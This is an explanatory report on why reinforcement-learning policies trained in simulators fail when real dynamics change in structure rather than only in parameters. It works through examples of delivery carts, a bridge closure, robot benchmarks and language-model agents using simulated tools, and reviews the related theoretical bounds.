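# Why policies trained in simulators fail when the real dynamics change in structure

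## How a policy is trained in a simulator

Sim-to-real transfer means training a controller in a computer simulation and then using it in the physical world. Engineers use it for walking robots, drones, robot hands and traffic systems. The controller is called a *policy*, a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on the current observations. Policies trained this way often work, but they can fail badly when the real world contains something that no setting of the simulator reproduces, such as a blocked road or a broken joint. These failures result from how training works and which parts of the simulator stay fixed during it.

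### States, actions and rewards

A small delivery cart that drives itself along pavements can serve as an example. Its *state* at any moment is the set of quantities that affect what can happen next: the cart's position, heading and speed, and the positions of the pedestrians. An *action* is one command to the motors and the steering. Each step also earns a *reward*, a number the designer uses to express the goal, such as one point for every metre gained towards the customer's door and minus a hundred for a collision. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ from the present state $s$ and action $a$, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The rule uses probabilities because the same command does not always move the cart equally far and because pedestrians are unpredictable.

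The cart has no direct access to its state. Its camera and wheel sensors supply *observations*, which are noisy and incomplete, and the policy has to work from those. A good policy is one with a high expected *return*, the sum of rewards over a whole trip:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less.

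Reinforcement learning finds such a policy by trial and error. The network starts with random weights, so at first the cart steers more or less at random. It drives until it arrives, crashes or runs out of time. In a typical method, the algorithm then compares the rewards that followed each action with the average expected from that state, and adjusts the weights to make the better actions more likely. The cart then drives again, perhaps millions of times. Many of these algorithms don't need a formula for the dynamics, only an environment in which to try actions.

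For most real-world problems, unconstrained trial and error is infeasible, costly or dangerous, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A half-trained cart can hit people. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) gives the example of a clinical trial, which cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while an algorithm converges. Even where nobody would get hurt, collecting real experience is slow because somebody has to carry the cart back to the start, charge it and repair it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of current practice, lists hardware cost and the dependence on human help among the main bottlenecks.

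In a simulator, a crash damages nothing and a reset takes no time. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time. A thousand simulated carts running at ten times real speed would gather more than a year of driving in an hour. *ZeroBot* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2026) trained a policy for moving an unfamiliar object within minutes, using a simulation built on the spot, and then ran the policy on the real robot with no further training.

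### What a simulator consists of

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes a simulator as a program that encodes a system's probabilistic behaviour and runs it to produce a record of how the system's state changes over time. Some simulators, such as warehouse models, jump from event to event, while others, such as physics engines for robots, solve differential equations in small time steps.

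The designer chooses *state variables*, the quantities the program keeps track of. For the cart, these might be position, heading and speed. *Equations or rules* update those variables from one moment to the next, such as laws of motion, a formula for friction, or a rule for how pedestrians walk. The equations contain *parameters*, numbers that anyone can change without rewriting the program, such as the cart's mass or the friction coefficient of the pavement. Each complete setting of the parameters, $\theta$, gives the dynamics $P_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$, and the *simulator family* is the set of these dynamics for all allowed $\theta$.

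The designer chooses the state variables and equations before training begins, and training does not change them. The learning algorithm changes the policy's weights, and other procedures, described below, change $\theta$. Neither adds a state variable that the designer left out. Aljalbout and colleagues give a step-by-step recipe for successful transfer. The first step is to represent every variable relevant to the application, and the last is to adjust the simulation parameters based on real performance and train again. Successful transfer therefore depends heavily on the first step.

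Battery voltage is an example of a variable that simulators easily leave out. In a real battery, it drops under load and with age, which reduces the motors' torque. Aljalbout and colleagues note that designers rarely model this, because the behaviour is strongly nonlinear and depends on the battery's history. In a simulator without a battery, the cart's motors deliver the same torque on the fiftieth hill as on the first.

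Traffic simulators also have parameters and a structure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning...*, trained a policy for electronic speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 near Nashville, using a commercial program that simulates individual vehicles. The simulated road was seven miles long, with four lanes and one busy on-ramp. Traffic entered at 1,850 vehicles per lane per hour for the first hour and at half that rate for the second, and 5% of drivers obeyed the signs. The inflow and the share of obedient drivers are parameters, and the team varied such settings when it tested the policy. The layout of the road and the rules by which simulated drivers follow one another and change lanes are part of the structure.

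### The gap between simulation and reality

A policy that earns a high return in the simulator may earn a lower one outside. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the sim-to-real gap of a policy as its performance in the simulator minus its performance in reality, on the same measure. With return as the measure, that is $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$. Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value and call it the *performance gap*, to keep it apart from the *reality gap*, which is the difference between the two environments themselves. For the dynamics they write the reality gap as

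$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\Big[D\big(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions lie. The average runs over states and actions that occur in reality, so an error about situations that never arise adds nothing.

One gap can be large while the other is small. A slow cart may tolerate a badly wrong friction coefficient that would send a fast one off a wet corner. The operator ultimately cares about $J_{\text{real}}$, and a small performance gap doesn't guarantee a good value, since a cart that stays parked in both the simulator and the real world has a gap of zero.

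Training tends to magnify the effect of a simulator's errors. The algorithm pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour earns the most simulated reward, and sometimes that behaviour is possible only because of a modelling error. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, the trained cart will take corners at speeds that depend on the extra grip.

Da and colleagues sort the mismatches by the part of the problem in which they arise. In a *dynamics* mismatch, the same action in the same state leads to different next states, or to the same ones with different probabilities. In an *observation* mismatch, the world may behave as simulated, but the sensor readings differ, for instance because of glare on the lens. In an *action* mismatch, commands are carried out differently. Many simulators execute them instantly, whereas real motors lag. In a *reward* mismatch, the simulated score may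 leave out something that matters in reality, or may depend on information that no real sensor supplies, such as the exact moment of a collision.

The borders between these categories are partly a matter of convention. One can treat motor lag as an action mismatch or as part of the dynamics, and *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, uses a shorter list of observation, dynamics and execution. The distinction still matters in practice, because better images won't help a cart that has the wrong model of its own brakes. A closed road or a seized wheel is a change in dynamics, though it may affect other things too.

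### Calibration and domain randomization

*Calibration*, which roboticists usually call system identification, means choosing the simulator's parameters $\theta$ so that its output fits real measurements. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a system for handling objects with a robot hand, sent smoothly oscillating position commands to each joint of the real arm and hand and recorded how the joint moved. It replayed the same commands in simulation and searched, joint by joint, for the stiffness and damping that brought the simulated motion closest to the recorded motion. This kind of calibration picks the $\theta$ that minimizes a sum such as $\sum_t \lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta) - s_t^{\text{real}} \rVert^2$.

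*Domain randomization* trains the policy on many parameter settings instead of a single best one. The engineer specifies a range or distribution $p(\theta)$, the program repeatedly draws new parameters from it during training, and the algorithm searches for one policy with a high average return over all the draws, $\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}[J_\theta(\pi)]$. Liu and David distinguish visual randomization, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which varies properties such as mass and joint friction. Domain randomization can easily be combined with calibration. *AdaDexTrack* first calibrates the joints, then randomizes the mass, friction and bounciness of the objects that the hand will hold.

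### Recorded real data

A policy can also learn from *recorded real data*, or offline data, which are states, actions and outcomes logged earlier on the real system, for instance while human operators drove the cart by remote control. These data capture the effects of real friction and real pedestrians without modelling assumptions. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such a log without any new trials.

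A log holds outcomes only for actions that somebody tried. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a shop that sells out. The shop's records show that customers bought every unit in stock, but not whether a larger order would also have sold out. Likewise, if the operators never took the cart down a steep ramp, no amount of computation on the log will show how it behaves there.

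Theorists express this as *coverage*. For each combination of state and action, they divide how often a candidate policy would reach it by how often it appears in the log, then take the largest ratio. When that ratio is large, learning needs far more data. If the policy relies on a combination absent from the log, the ratio is infinite, and then, as Steier explains, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the log need not cover everything, since the aim is only to find one near-optimal policy. The log must still cover what that policy would do, and the learner cannot choose what past operators tried.

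### Two policies that transferred

The speed-limit policy from Nashville went live on 8 March 2024, on 67 signs along 17 miles of motorway, and made about 34 million decisions in its first six months. Hand-written safety rules could overrule it. Signs with the usual maximum of 70 miles per hour displayed its choice unaltered about 98% of the time. Across all signs, the share was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound, mainly because some signs had a lower legal maximum than any in the training simulation. Zhang and colleagues found that the policy responded to unexpected congestion with 75% less delay than the rule-based program it replaced. It probably helps that queues behind a crash and queues behind a busy on-ramp produce similar local readings of speed and road occupancy, and that both require a lower limit. The team also reports a 26% fall in the crash rate, but that figure is preliminary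 and compares the road with variable limits to the same road before it had any, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the learned policy in particular.

This success came despite a measurable reality gap. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary paper, compared observations from ten simulated runs with observations from ten real rush hours. The simulated runs differed little from one another and the real rush hours differed somewhat, but the difference between simulation and reality was larger than either. The real sensors also reported every 30 seconds, while those in training had reported once a minute. The policy still coped, at least in the sense that the safety rules seldom had to intervene.

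The other case, Sony AI's table-tennis robot Ace, is faster and leaves less room for error. *Inside Project Ace* (Sony AI, 2026) describes how engineers trained the robot's striking skills entirely in simulation and moved them to the real arm without further tuning. *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (Sony AI, 2026) reports that Ace won matches against seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, though more than half of those sessions were internal assessments without outside umpires. The team used a form of domain randomization for Ace's serves. It had earlier simulated every serve with the same ball toss. When it simulated a range of tosses instead, far fewer of the resulting serves failed on the real robot.

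Stronger opponents, who hit the ball harder than earlier ones had, also exposed an error in the simulator. The model of the ball's flight overestimated air drag on very fast shots, so smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. The team used data from the new matches to update its models of flight, table bounce and racket contact, revising both the physics formulas and the machine-learning models that correct the formulas' predictions.

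## The difference between wrong parameters and wrong structure

A wrong formula needs a different repair from a wrong parameter, because tuning the parameter doesn't correct the formula's shape. When Ace's smashes flew too far, its engineers could have lowered the drag coefficient. But if the simulated drag was already about right for ordinary shots, this would have fixed the smashes while making the simulation of slower shots less accurate.

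### A van, a bridge and a tunnel

A delivery van crosses a river several times a day, by a bridge or by a tunnel. The tunnel always takes 16 minutes. The engineer who writes the simulator knows only that the bridge takes between 8 and 14 minutes, so the bridge time becomes an adjustable parameter $\theta$ within that range. The state variables are the van's location and the clock. An action is a choice of crossing, and each minute on the road subtracts one point from the score.

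Suppose the real bridge takes 11 minutes to cross. The simulator reproduces it exactly when $\theta = 11$. The engineer may not know this value at first, but will find it by timing a few crossings.

Then one morning a lorry overturns on the bridge, and the police close it for 90 minutes. The program has no state for "bridge blocked". For any $\theta$ the engineer picks, a simulated van crosses the bridge within 14 minutes, so the bridge is faster than the tunnel in every simulated world. Timing more crossings doesn't help either. Nine ordinary crossings of 11 minutes and one of 101 average 20 minutes. The closest allowed value is 14, which is too long for the ordinary mornings and too short for the blocked one.

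### Formal definitions

Uncertainty is *parametric* if the real dynamics $P_{\text{real}}$ equal the simulator's dynamics $P_\theta$ for some unknown $\theta$ in the allowed set $\Theta$.

Statisticians have long studied models with the wrong structure. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan treat a model as inadequate when its predictions disagree with observations under "even the best-fitting parameter values". *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) uses a stricter definition, in which a model is inexact if no parameter values make it equal to the physical system at every input. By that standard, practically every simulator has the wrong structure, since, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out, there are no perfect simulators. A useful definition has to ignore errors that are too small to matter or that occur only in situations that never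 arise.

Error is therefore *structural* when even the best parameter setting leaves a gap larger than the task tolerates:

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\max_{\pi\in\{\pi_{\text{dep}},\,\pi_{\text{good}}\}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\Big[D\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big] \;>\; \varepsilon$$

Here $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions that policy $\pi$ produces in the real world, $D$ measures the distance between two predictions, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. A *structural change* is a change in $P_{\text{real}}$ during deployment that makes this inequality true when it was false before.

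The formula covers two policies, the deployed one and a good one, because checking only the deployed policy can miss a serious error. Suppose the city widens the tunnel and the trip through it drops to 6 minutes, but the simulated trip still takes 16. If a van always uses the bridge, the simulator's predictions about its trips stay correct, even though each crossing takes five minutes longer than it would through the tunnel.

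A result by Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, shows what structural error does to learning. Their learner draws $m$ state-action pairs from a fixed distribution, observes the real outcomes, picks the best-fitting model from a given class, and computes the policy that is optimal in that model. With high probability, the real cost of this policy $\hat\pi$ exceeds that of any rival $\pi'$ by at most

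$$\frac{c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'}}{2}\; H\;\big(\epsilon_{\text{model}}+\epsilon_{\text{sample}}(m)\big)$$

The two $c$ terms are the two policies' coverage ratios, described earlier. $H$ is a scaling factor that grows as the policy has to look further ahead. The sampling error $\epsilon_{\text{sample}}$ comes from limited data and typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a hundred times more data cuts it to a tenth. The modelling error $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the smallest average error that any model in the class can achieve. It is zero if the class contains the real system; otherwise, collecting more data does not reduce it.

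The bound is too loose to use for choosing $\varepsilon$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, $H$ is 9,900, while the total costs of two policies can't differ by more than 100. Even with perfect coverage, the guarantee is informative only if the model's error is below about 0.01, out of a maximum of 2. In practice, somebody has to judge the tolerance from the task, and a dispatcher, for example, might accept an error of two minutes.

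The choice of $D$ also matters. Ross and Bagnell add up the absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities. By that measure, a simulator that predicts a crossing of exactly 14 minutes is equally wrong whether the real crossing takes exactly 14.5 minutes or the bridge is closed, because it gives the true outcome a probability of zero in both cases. A distance measured in minutes distinguishes the two cases. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes an existing method that weights prediction errors by the gradient of the value function (the expected future reward from each state), so that an error counts for more where it matters to the current policy.

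Terminology varies between fields. Shi's lecture slides *Sim2Real Robot Learning* (2026) contrast parametric mismatches, such as a wrong mass or friction coefficient, with "non-parametric" ones, where the simulator omits an effect such as complex aerodynamics or the behaviour of tyres off road. Ross and Bagnell call a problem realizable if the model class contains the real system and agnostic if it may not. Others use the term "misspecified models", sometimes very broadly. The call for the NeurIPS workshop *From Bad Models to Good Policies*, for example, includes models that are merely too hard to solve.

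### Ways for a structure to be wrong

The simplest structural error is a *missing state variable*, such as the charge of the cart's battery. Suppose the motors deliver 10 units of torque on a full battery and 7 on a nearly empty one. A simulator with one constant torque can match the first hill or the last, but a compromise of 8.5 matches neither. A missing variable that stays constant for a whole run does less harm, because adjusting some parameter can usually compensate for it. If the cart carried a heavier battery all day, a larger mass in the simulator would account for it.

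The crash on the bridge is a *missing event*. The simulator has a bridge, a van and a clock, but no rule for closing the bridge. One could equally call this a missing variable with the values "open" and "blocked". The categories overlap elsewhere too, and are mainly useful as a checklist for finding omissions.

A *missing interaction* occurs when things that the simulator treats separately affect one another. Parikh and colleagues give the example of two stores that serve the same customers. When one runs out of stock, sales at the other rise, which a model that treats each store separately can't reproduce. Similarly, if a firm sends forty vans through the tunnel at once, they may slow one another down, but the simulated crossing always takes 16 minutes. People are an especially common source of missing interactions. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated humans usually follow predefined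 motion patterns with a few basic reactions to the robot, which a policy can learn to exploit.

With a *wrong functional form*, the simulator contains the right quantities but relates them by the wrong equation. For example, a simulator might make air drag grow in proportion to speed when it actually grows with the square of speed. An engineer who fits the drag coefficient at 5 metres per second then gets the right drag at that speed but only a quarter of the right drag at 20. Other fields make the same distinction. In studies of air pollution, *Estimating the Health Effects of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation Strategies* treats the slope of the relation between exposure and illness as a parameter, and the shape of that relation, which could be a straight line, a curve, or a line that begins only above some threshold, as a structural question. *The state of macro-energy systems research* contrasts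 the cost of a solar panel, a parametric uncertainty, with the form of the function that represents people's preferences, a structural one. It adds that energy modellers have historically paid less attention to structural uncertainty, and that the usual methods for uncertain parameters, such as running the model on many random draws, often leave it out.

Finally, the *effect of an action* can change. If a technician swaps the connections to the cart's two wheel motors, each steering command turns the cart in the opposite direction. If the simulator only varies motor strength between 80% and 120% of normal, no setting reproduces this reversal. Parikh and colleagues describe a commercial example, in which a new product changes how sales respond to the amount of stock on the shelf. Their own analysis assumes that the relation between action and outcome stays fixed and that only the mix of unrecorded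 conditions changes over time.

### Wrong from the start, or wrong after a change

A simulator can have the wrong structure from the start, or it can be accurate at first and become wrong because the world changes. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, distinguishes simulators that never reproduced the real physics properly from fixed simulators that become inaccurate as the accelerator drifts with temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling.

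The difference affects what recorded data can reveal. Last year's logs can show that the simulator's drag formula was always wrong, if somebody flew or drove fast enough, but they can't show a barrier that the city put up this morning. Parikh and colleagues isolate the effect of such a change by assuming that their simulator is exactly right for the historical period, so that any later loss comes from the change alone.

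Whether a rare event counts as a change in the dynamics depends on the time scale. If lorries overturn on the bridge about twice a year, the real dynamics have always included a small chance of closure, and a simulator without closures was wrong from the start. But if the van's only state variables are location and clock, then at 9:40 on the day of a closure the same action in the same state no longer has its usual result, which can reasonably be called a change. Both descriptions are correct, but this report uses the second for incidents that begin while a policy is running, because it is closer to what the deployed policy has to deal with.

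### Noise, drift and unfamiliar states

A wrong prediction doesn't by itself show that the structure is wrong. If bridge times vary at random from 9 to 13 minutes and the simulator produces the same spread, the simulator is right, even though it doesn't predict each crossing to the minute. One slow trip is weak evidence against it. But if an outcome has probability zero under every $\theta$, observing it once is enough to show that the structure is wrong, provided the measurement is correct. A van still on the bridge after an hour would be such an outcome.

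Random variation can also have the wrong structure. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that simulators tend to omit real disturbances, such as loose debris on the ground, or replace them with simple bell-curve noise, which doesn't cluster in space and time as real disturbances do. Suppose the delay on each of the van's ten daily crossings has a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If the delays are independent, the day's total has a standard deviation of about 6 minutes. If rain slows all ten crossings equally, it is 20 minutes. A planner who promises delivery times needs to know which case applies, but a simulator that draws each delay separately gives about 6 minutes whatever average delay it uses.

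A parameter can also *drift* slowly. As traffic grows over a year, the usual bridge time might rise from 10 minutes to 12. No single $\theta$ fits the whole year, but some $\theta$ fits each week, so an engineer who recalibrates weekly stays close to the true value. Parikh and colleagues assume a limit on how far conditions can move from one period to the next, and note that a sudden shock violates this assumption. But speed alone doesn't make a change structural. Some $\theta$ still fits if the bridge time jumps from 10 minutes to 13 overnight, and a drift slow enough to escape notice can eventually produce dynamics that no $\theta$ fits, as when brake pads wear down to bare metal.

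A policy can also fail in an *unfamiliar state* even when the dynamics have not changed. Ross and Bagnell illustrate this with a model helicopter. Engineers fit a model to flight data from near the desired path, for example by watching an expert pilot. The policy computed from that model then strays into regions with little data, where the helicopter flies badly because the model's predictions are poor. If the model class contains the real helicopter, data from the new regions will fix the problem. Ross and Bagnell's method collects these data by repeatedly flying the current policy and refitting the model. The fix is easier in a simulator with sound equations, because the engineer only has to start some training runs in the neglected states. Starting more runs at the foot of the simulated bridge, however, would not give the van's policy any experience of a closure.

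### Hard cases

A large change in dynamics can still be a change in parameters only. Among other changes to simulated walking robots, *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for policies that face altered dynamics, multiplies gravity by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5. Doubling gravity is a drastic change for a walking robot, but it changes only one number in the physics engine. *MOBODY* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, prints the configuration line that halves gravity by setting it to 4.905 metres per second squared. Doubled gravity is therefore parametric for any simulator in which gravity is adjustable, though a policy may still fail under it, especially if nobody varied gravity in training.

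Whether a broken joint is a parametric or a structural change depends on which parameters the family of simulators varies. Lyu and colleagues encode broken joints by narrowing the range of angles through which a joint can turn. For a robot hand, they cut the range of the index finger and thumb to a half, a quarter or an eighth. The physics engine already had a setting for joint limits, so the broken joint is parametric relative to a family in which those limits vary. It is structural relative to a family that varies only mass and friction, because no change in mass stops a finger from bending. The encoding covers only one sort of damage. The joint still moves perfectly within its smaller range, whereas a real damaged joint may grind, wobble or jam intermittently.

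The benchmark's mazes more closely resemble the blocked bridge. A four-legged robot has to reach a goal, and Lyu and colleagues move the walls but keep the robot, start and goal the same, using six layouts for each of three maze sizes. Whether a wall is a parameter depends on the training set-up. If the program reads the map from a file and the engineer draws new maps during training, a closed corridor is one more setting. If every training run uses the same map, the policy is trained on only one arrangement of walls. A physics engine must be able to simulate every altered world in such a benchmark, so the results concern changes outside the family used for training and are weaker evidence about effects that no engine reproduces.

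Friction is the reverse of the gravity case, because a tiny change can have a large effect. A cart with all its wheels driven can climb a wet ramp of 10 degrees only if the friction coefficient is above the tangent of that angle, about 0.176, so it climbs at 0.18 but its wheels spin at 0.17. A simulator that computes grip from the friction coefficient reproduces this jump, so the error is parametric, however abrupt the result. But some simple vehicle models assume that wheels roll without slipping, so no parameter value makes them spin, and the same drop of 0.01 is structural. Most robot simulators use simplified contact models to run faster, and these fall between the two extremes. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, real contacts switch between sticking, slipping and separating, and the friction varies with speed, which simplified models often fail to capture. An ordinary traffic jam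 is also a borderline case, because whether the error is parametric or structural depends on how the simulator represents queues.

### Agents trained on simulated tools

The same problem arises in software. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as searching a database, booking a flight or sending a message, usually by calling an external service through its programming interface. The service's reply and any change to stored data serve as the next state. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that researchers should treat the unreliability of these agents as a sim-to-real problem. They say that agents trained under idealized conditions act as if every call will succeed at once, while real services time out, fail partway or return incomplete data.

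The way developers build simulated tools makes such omissions likely. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a language model simulates the tool. Its instructions are to return an error if the agent's call has the wrong format, and otherwise to return the matching result from a reference conversation or, if there is none, to "generate reasonable results". Under these rules, a well-formed call normally gets a sensible answer. *GTM* (2025) presents a single model that simulates many tools, and lists among its advantages that developers no longer have to debug network issues. This saves work during training, but a deployed agent will encounter network faults.

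*MCP-Persona* (2026) describes a test that comes close to separating wrong parameters from wrong structure. A simulated tool may give a wrong answer because its database lacks a particular user, which is easy to fix, or because its logic is wrong. To isolate the logic, the researchers reconstructed the exact state of the real service before each recorded call and loaded it into the simulator. A baseline simulator still returned generic error messages where the real servers gave specific codes and formats. A simulator written as program code scored roughly three times as high as the baseline on two measures of textual similarity to the real replies.

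Whether a new kind of error counts as structural depends on its consequences. If the real tool reports a familiar failure in different words and retrying is still the right response, the mismatch is in the observations. If failures are only more frequent than in training, and the simulator has a setting for the failure rate, the mismatch is parametric. The mismatch is structural if a real payment service can charge the customer's card and then time out before confirming, while every call in the simulator either succeeds or fails without effect. No failure rate in that simulator produces this outcome. An agent that has learned to retry after every error will charge the customer twice.

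When the simulator is itself a language model, it is harder to say which dynamics belong to the family, because the model could in principle write any reply, including one about a half-completed payment. The tolerance in the definition deals with this. If the simulated service almost never produces the real service's reply, and its later replies don't reflect that the money has gone, the gap on those calls is still large.

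Evidence on how much this matters is fairly new and measures several things at once. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) reports that the performance of leading language models fell by as much as 63.2% when researchers added the complications of real interfaces, which include both ad-hoc formatting rules and tasks that the agent has no way to complete. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) examines whether such failures are artefacts of artificial tests. Its researchers replaced a simulated distance calculator with a live driving-distance service from the mapping company Amap, retrained their agents on real replies, and then introduced errors and empty results. The agents' accuracy followed the same trends as before. However, *Agent World Model* (2026) reports strong results on three benchmarks for agents trained only in 1,000 synthetic environments, each built from code and a database,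 so simulated tools can evidently teach skills that carry over to tools the agent has never used. It is harder to show that training carries over to new kinds of failure. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests 22 types of disturbance, found that training a small model of three billion weights on randomized disturbances helped it only partially with unfamiliar changes in how tools respond.

### The objection that a richer simulator removes the distinction

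Whether each of these hard cases counted as wrong parameters or wrong structure depended on the simulator, so one might object that perhaps there are no structural errors, only simulators with too few parameters. If the van's simulator had a variable for "bridge blocked", with parameters for how often closures happen and how long they last, the crash would be one more parameter setting. The jammed joint and the half-completed payment could be handled the same way.

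The objection is right that the distinction is relative to a family. *Estimating the Health Effects of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation Strategies* defines parametric uncertainty as uncertainty about parameters "conditional on a specific structure". Whether a blocked bridge is a structural change therefore depends on the simulator, including the range of values it allows. If roadworks slow the bridge to 25 minutes, that is outside a family that stops at 14, although the engineer can fix this by entering a larger number.

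But somebody has to know which parameters to add. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) divides a simulator's discrepancy from reality into two parts. Modellers can measure the *internal* part by varying numbers in the program that they normally hold fixed, refining the time steps, or adding a little noise to each update. Experiments on the program can't measure the *external* part, which includes processes that the modellers know they have left out and features that nobody knew to include.

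For the external part, Goldstein and colleagues describe a method that resembles the objection. The modeller imagines a better simulator, the *reified* model, which has extra parameters and differs from reality only by unstructured error. In an application to Atlantic ocean circulation, the reified model had a notional extra compartment for flows that the existing model lacked. Nobody has written the reified model, so the modeller can't run it, but can build a statistical stand-in from judgements about how it would differ from the present model. This is a sensible way to widen the error bars on a forecast, but a policy trained in the stand-in would still be trained inside another family, with its own omissions.

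An engineer could make every transition probability a free parameter, so that the family contains all possible dynamics on the chosen states. This would remove errors of functional form, but identifying the correct dynamics would require real data about every action in every state. Parikh and colleagues analyse a model of this type, in which each combination of state and action has its own entry, estimated only from observations of that combination. If nobody tries an action in a given state, its entry keeps the original simulator's value even after the real response has changed, which they call *lock-in*.

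Each policy trains in one particular simulator, even if others are possible. If a van crashes because its simulator had no blocked state, an engineer can add one in an afternoon, but the van's policy had already been trained without it.

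## Why training on many parameter values does not cover a structural change

Engineers who doubt a simulator's parameters often use domain randomization, which here means training one policy on many parameter settings. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, gave an early reason to expect this to work. They trained a network only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. They suggested that with enough variety in training, the real world may look to the network like "just another variation".

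Their experiment varied images. For dynamics, the argument needs three premises: 

- The real dynamics lie in the simulator family, or close to it. 
- Training samples that part of the family often enough. 
- A single policy can do well there, either because one way of acting suits every member of the family or because the policy can tell from experience which member it is in. 

If all three premises hold, the policy should work in reality without training on any real data. A structural change makes the first premise false by definition and usually undermines the other two.

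### Whether reality lies in the family

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) stated this argument as theorems in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They treat the simulator as a set of Markov decision processes, one for each parameter setting. Each process consists of states, actions, dynamics and rewards. An ideal learner finds the policy with the highest average return over random draws from this set. They then ask how much worse this policy performs in the real world than the best policy for the real world. This differs from the sim-to-real gap defined earlier, which compares the same policy in the simulator and in the real world.

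For a set of $M$ processes and episodes of $H$ steps, they prove that the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

Here $D$ limits the expected time that a well-chosen policy needs to get from any state to any other. The total reward can grow in proportion to $H$, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. If each pair of processes in the set differs clearly in at least one state and action, the bound grows only with powers of $\log H$.

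One step of the proof depends on the first premise. Suppose that some policy falls short by at most $C$ in each of the $M$ processes in the set. The randomized policy has the highest average return across the set, so its average shortfall is also at most $C$. Because a shortfall can't be negative, the randomized policy's shortfall in any one process is at most $MC$. This limits its shortfall in the real world only if the real world is one of the $M$ processes, which Chen and colleagues state as an assumption. In a world outside the set, such as one with a closed bridge, the proof puts no limit on the policy's shortfall.

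A more recent approach fits the randomization to recorded real data before training begins. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a version that chooses the centre and spread of a bell curve over the parameters to make the recorded transitions as likely as possible. They prove that the curve narrows around the true parameter values as the data grow, provided that the real system belongs to the family and the data can distinguish the true parameters from others. If the data can't distinguish them, for instance because the van's log contains only tunnel trips, the fit approaches a set of parameter values that explain the data equally well.

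Fickinger and colleagues also assume that every recorded transition has a reasonable probability under every curve the method might fit. A single hour-long crossing in the van's log violates this, because its probability is zero at every allowed bridge time, so no setting fits better than any other. They briefly consider a real system outside the family. If their other conditions hold, then with unlimited data the method converges on whichever curve gives the data the highest likelihood, even though every simulator in the family is wrong.

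### Whether training samples the right part

Most physical parameters vary continuously, so the family has infinitely many members and a random draw almost never equals the real system. For this case, Chen and colleagues require that similar parameter settings give the policy similar returns, and their bound divides by the probability that a draw lands near the real system. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, object that in continuous problems this probability is usually too small for the bound to be useful.

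As a rough calculation, suppose a simulator has ten parameters, and a draw counts as near the real system only if each parameter falls in the right tenth of its range. Only one in ten billion draws would be near. If the engineer doubles every range in the hope of including more of reality, near draws become another 1,024 times rarer.

This weakness in the guarantee doesn't prove that wide randomization fails in practice. Neighbouring settings often require similar actions, so a policy can learn from draws far from the real dynamics. After a structural change, though, the probability of a draw close to them is zero, and more training doesn't raise it.

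### Whether one policy can serve every member

If the same action is best throughout the family, as taking the bridge is for the van, the policy doesn't need to identify which member it is in. More often the best action depends on the parameters, and the policy has to infer them. A cart's policy might detect in the first few metres that the wheels are slipping and slow the cart down for the rest of the trip. This requires a memory of its past actions and observations. Chen and colleagues' guarantee depends on such a memory. Without one, a policy can in the worst case keep losing reward at every step. Some legged robots use the same idea to adapt quickly.

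A policy with memory learns in training to tell the members of the family apart, but a structural change can produce a history that none of them would produce. In Chen and colleagues' model, the parameters also stay fixed for a whole episode. A bridge that takes 11 minutes on twenty crossings and is closed on the next doesn't fit any single draw of the parameters, so the policy has had no training in how to respond.

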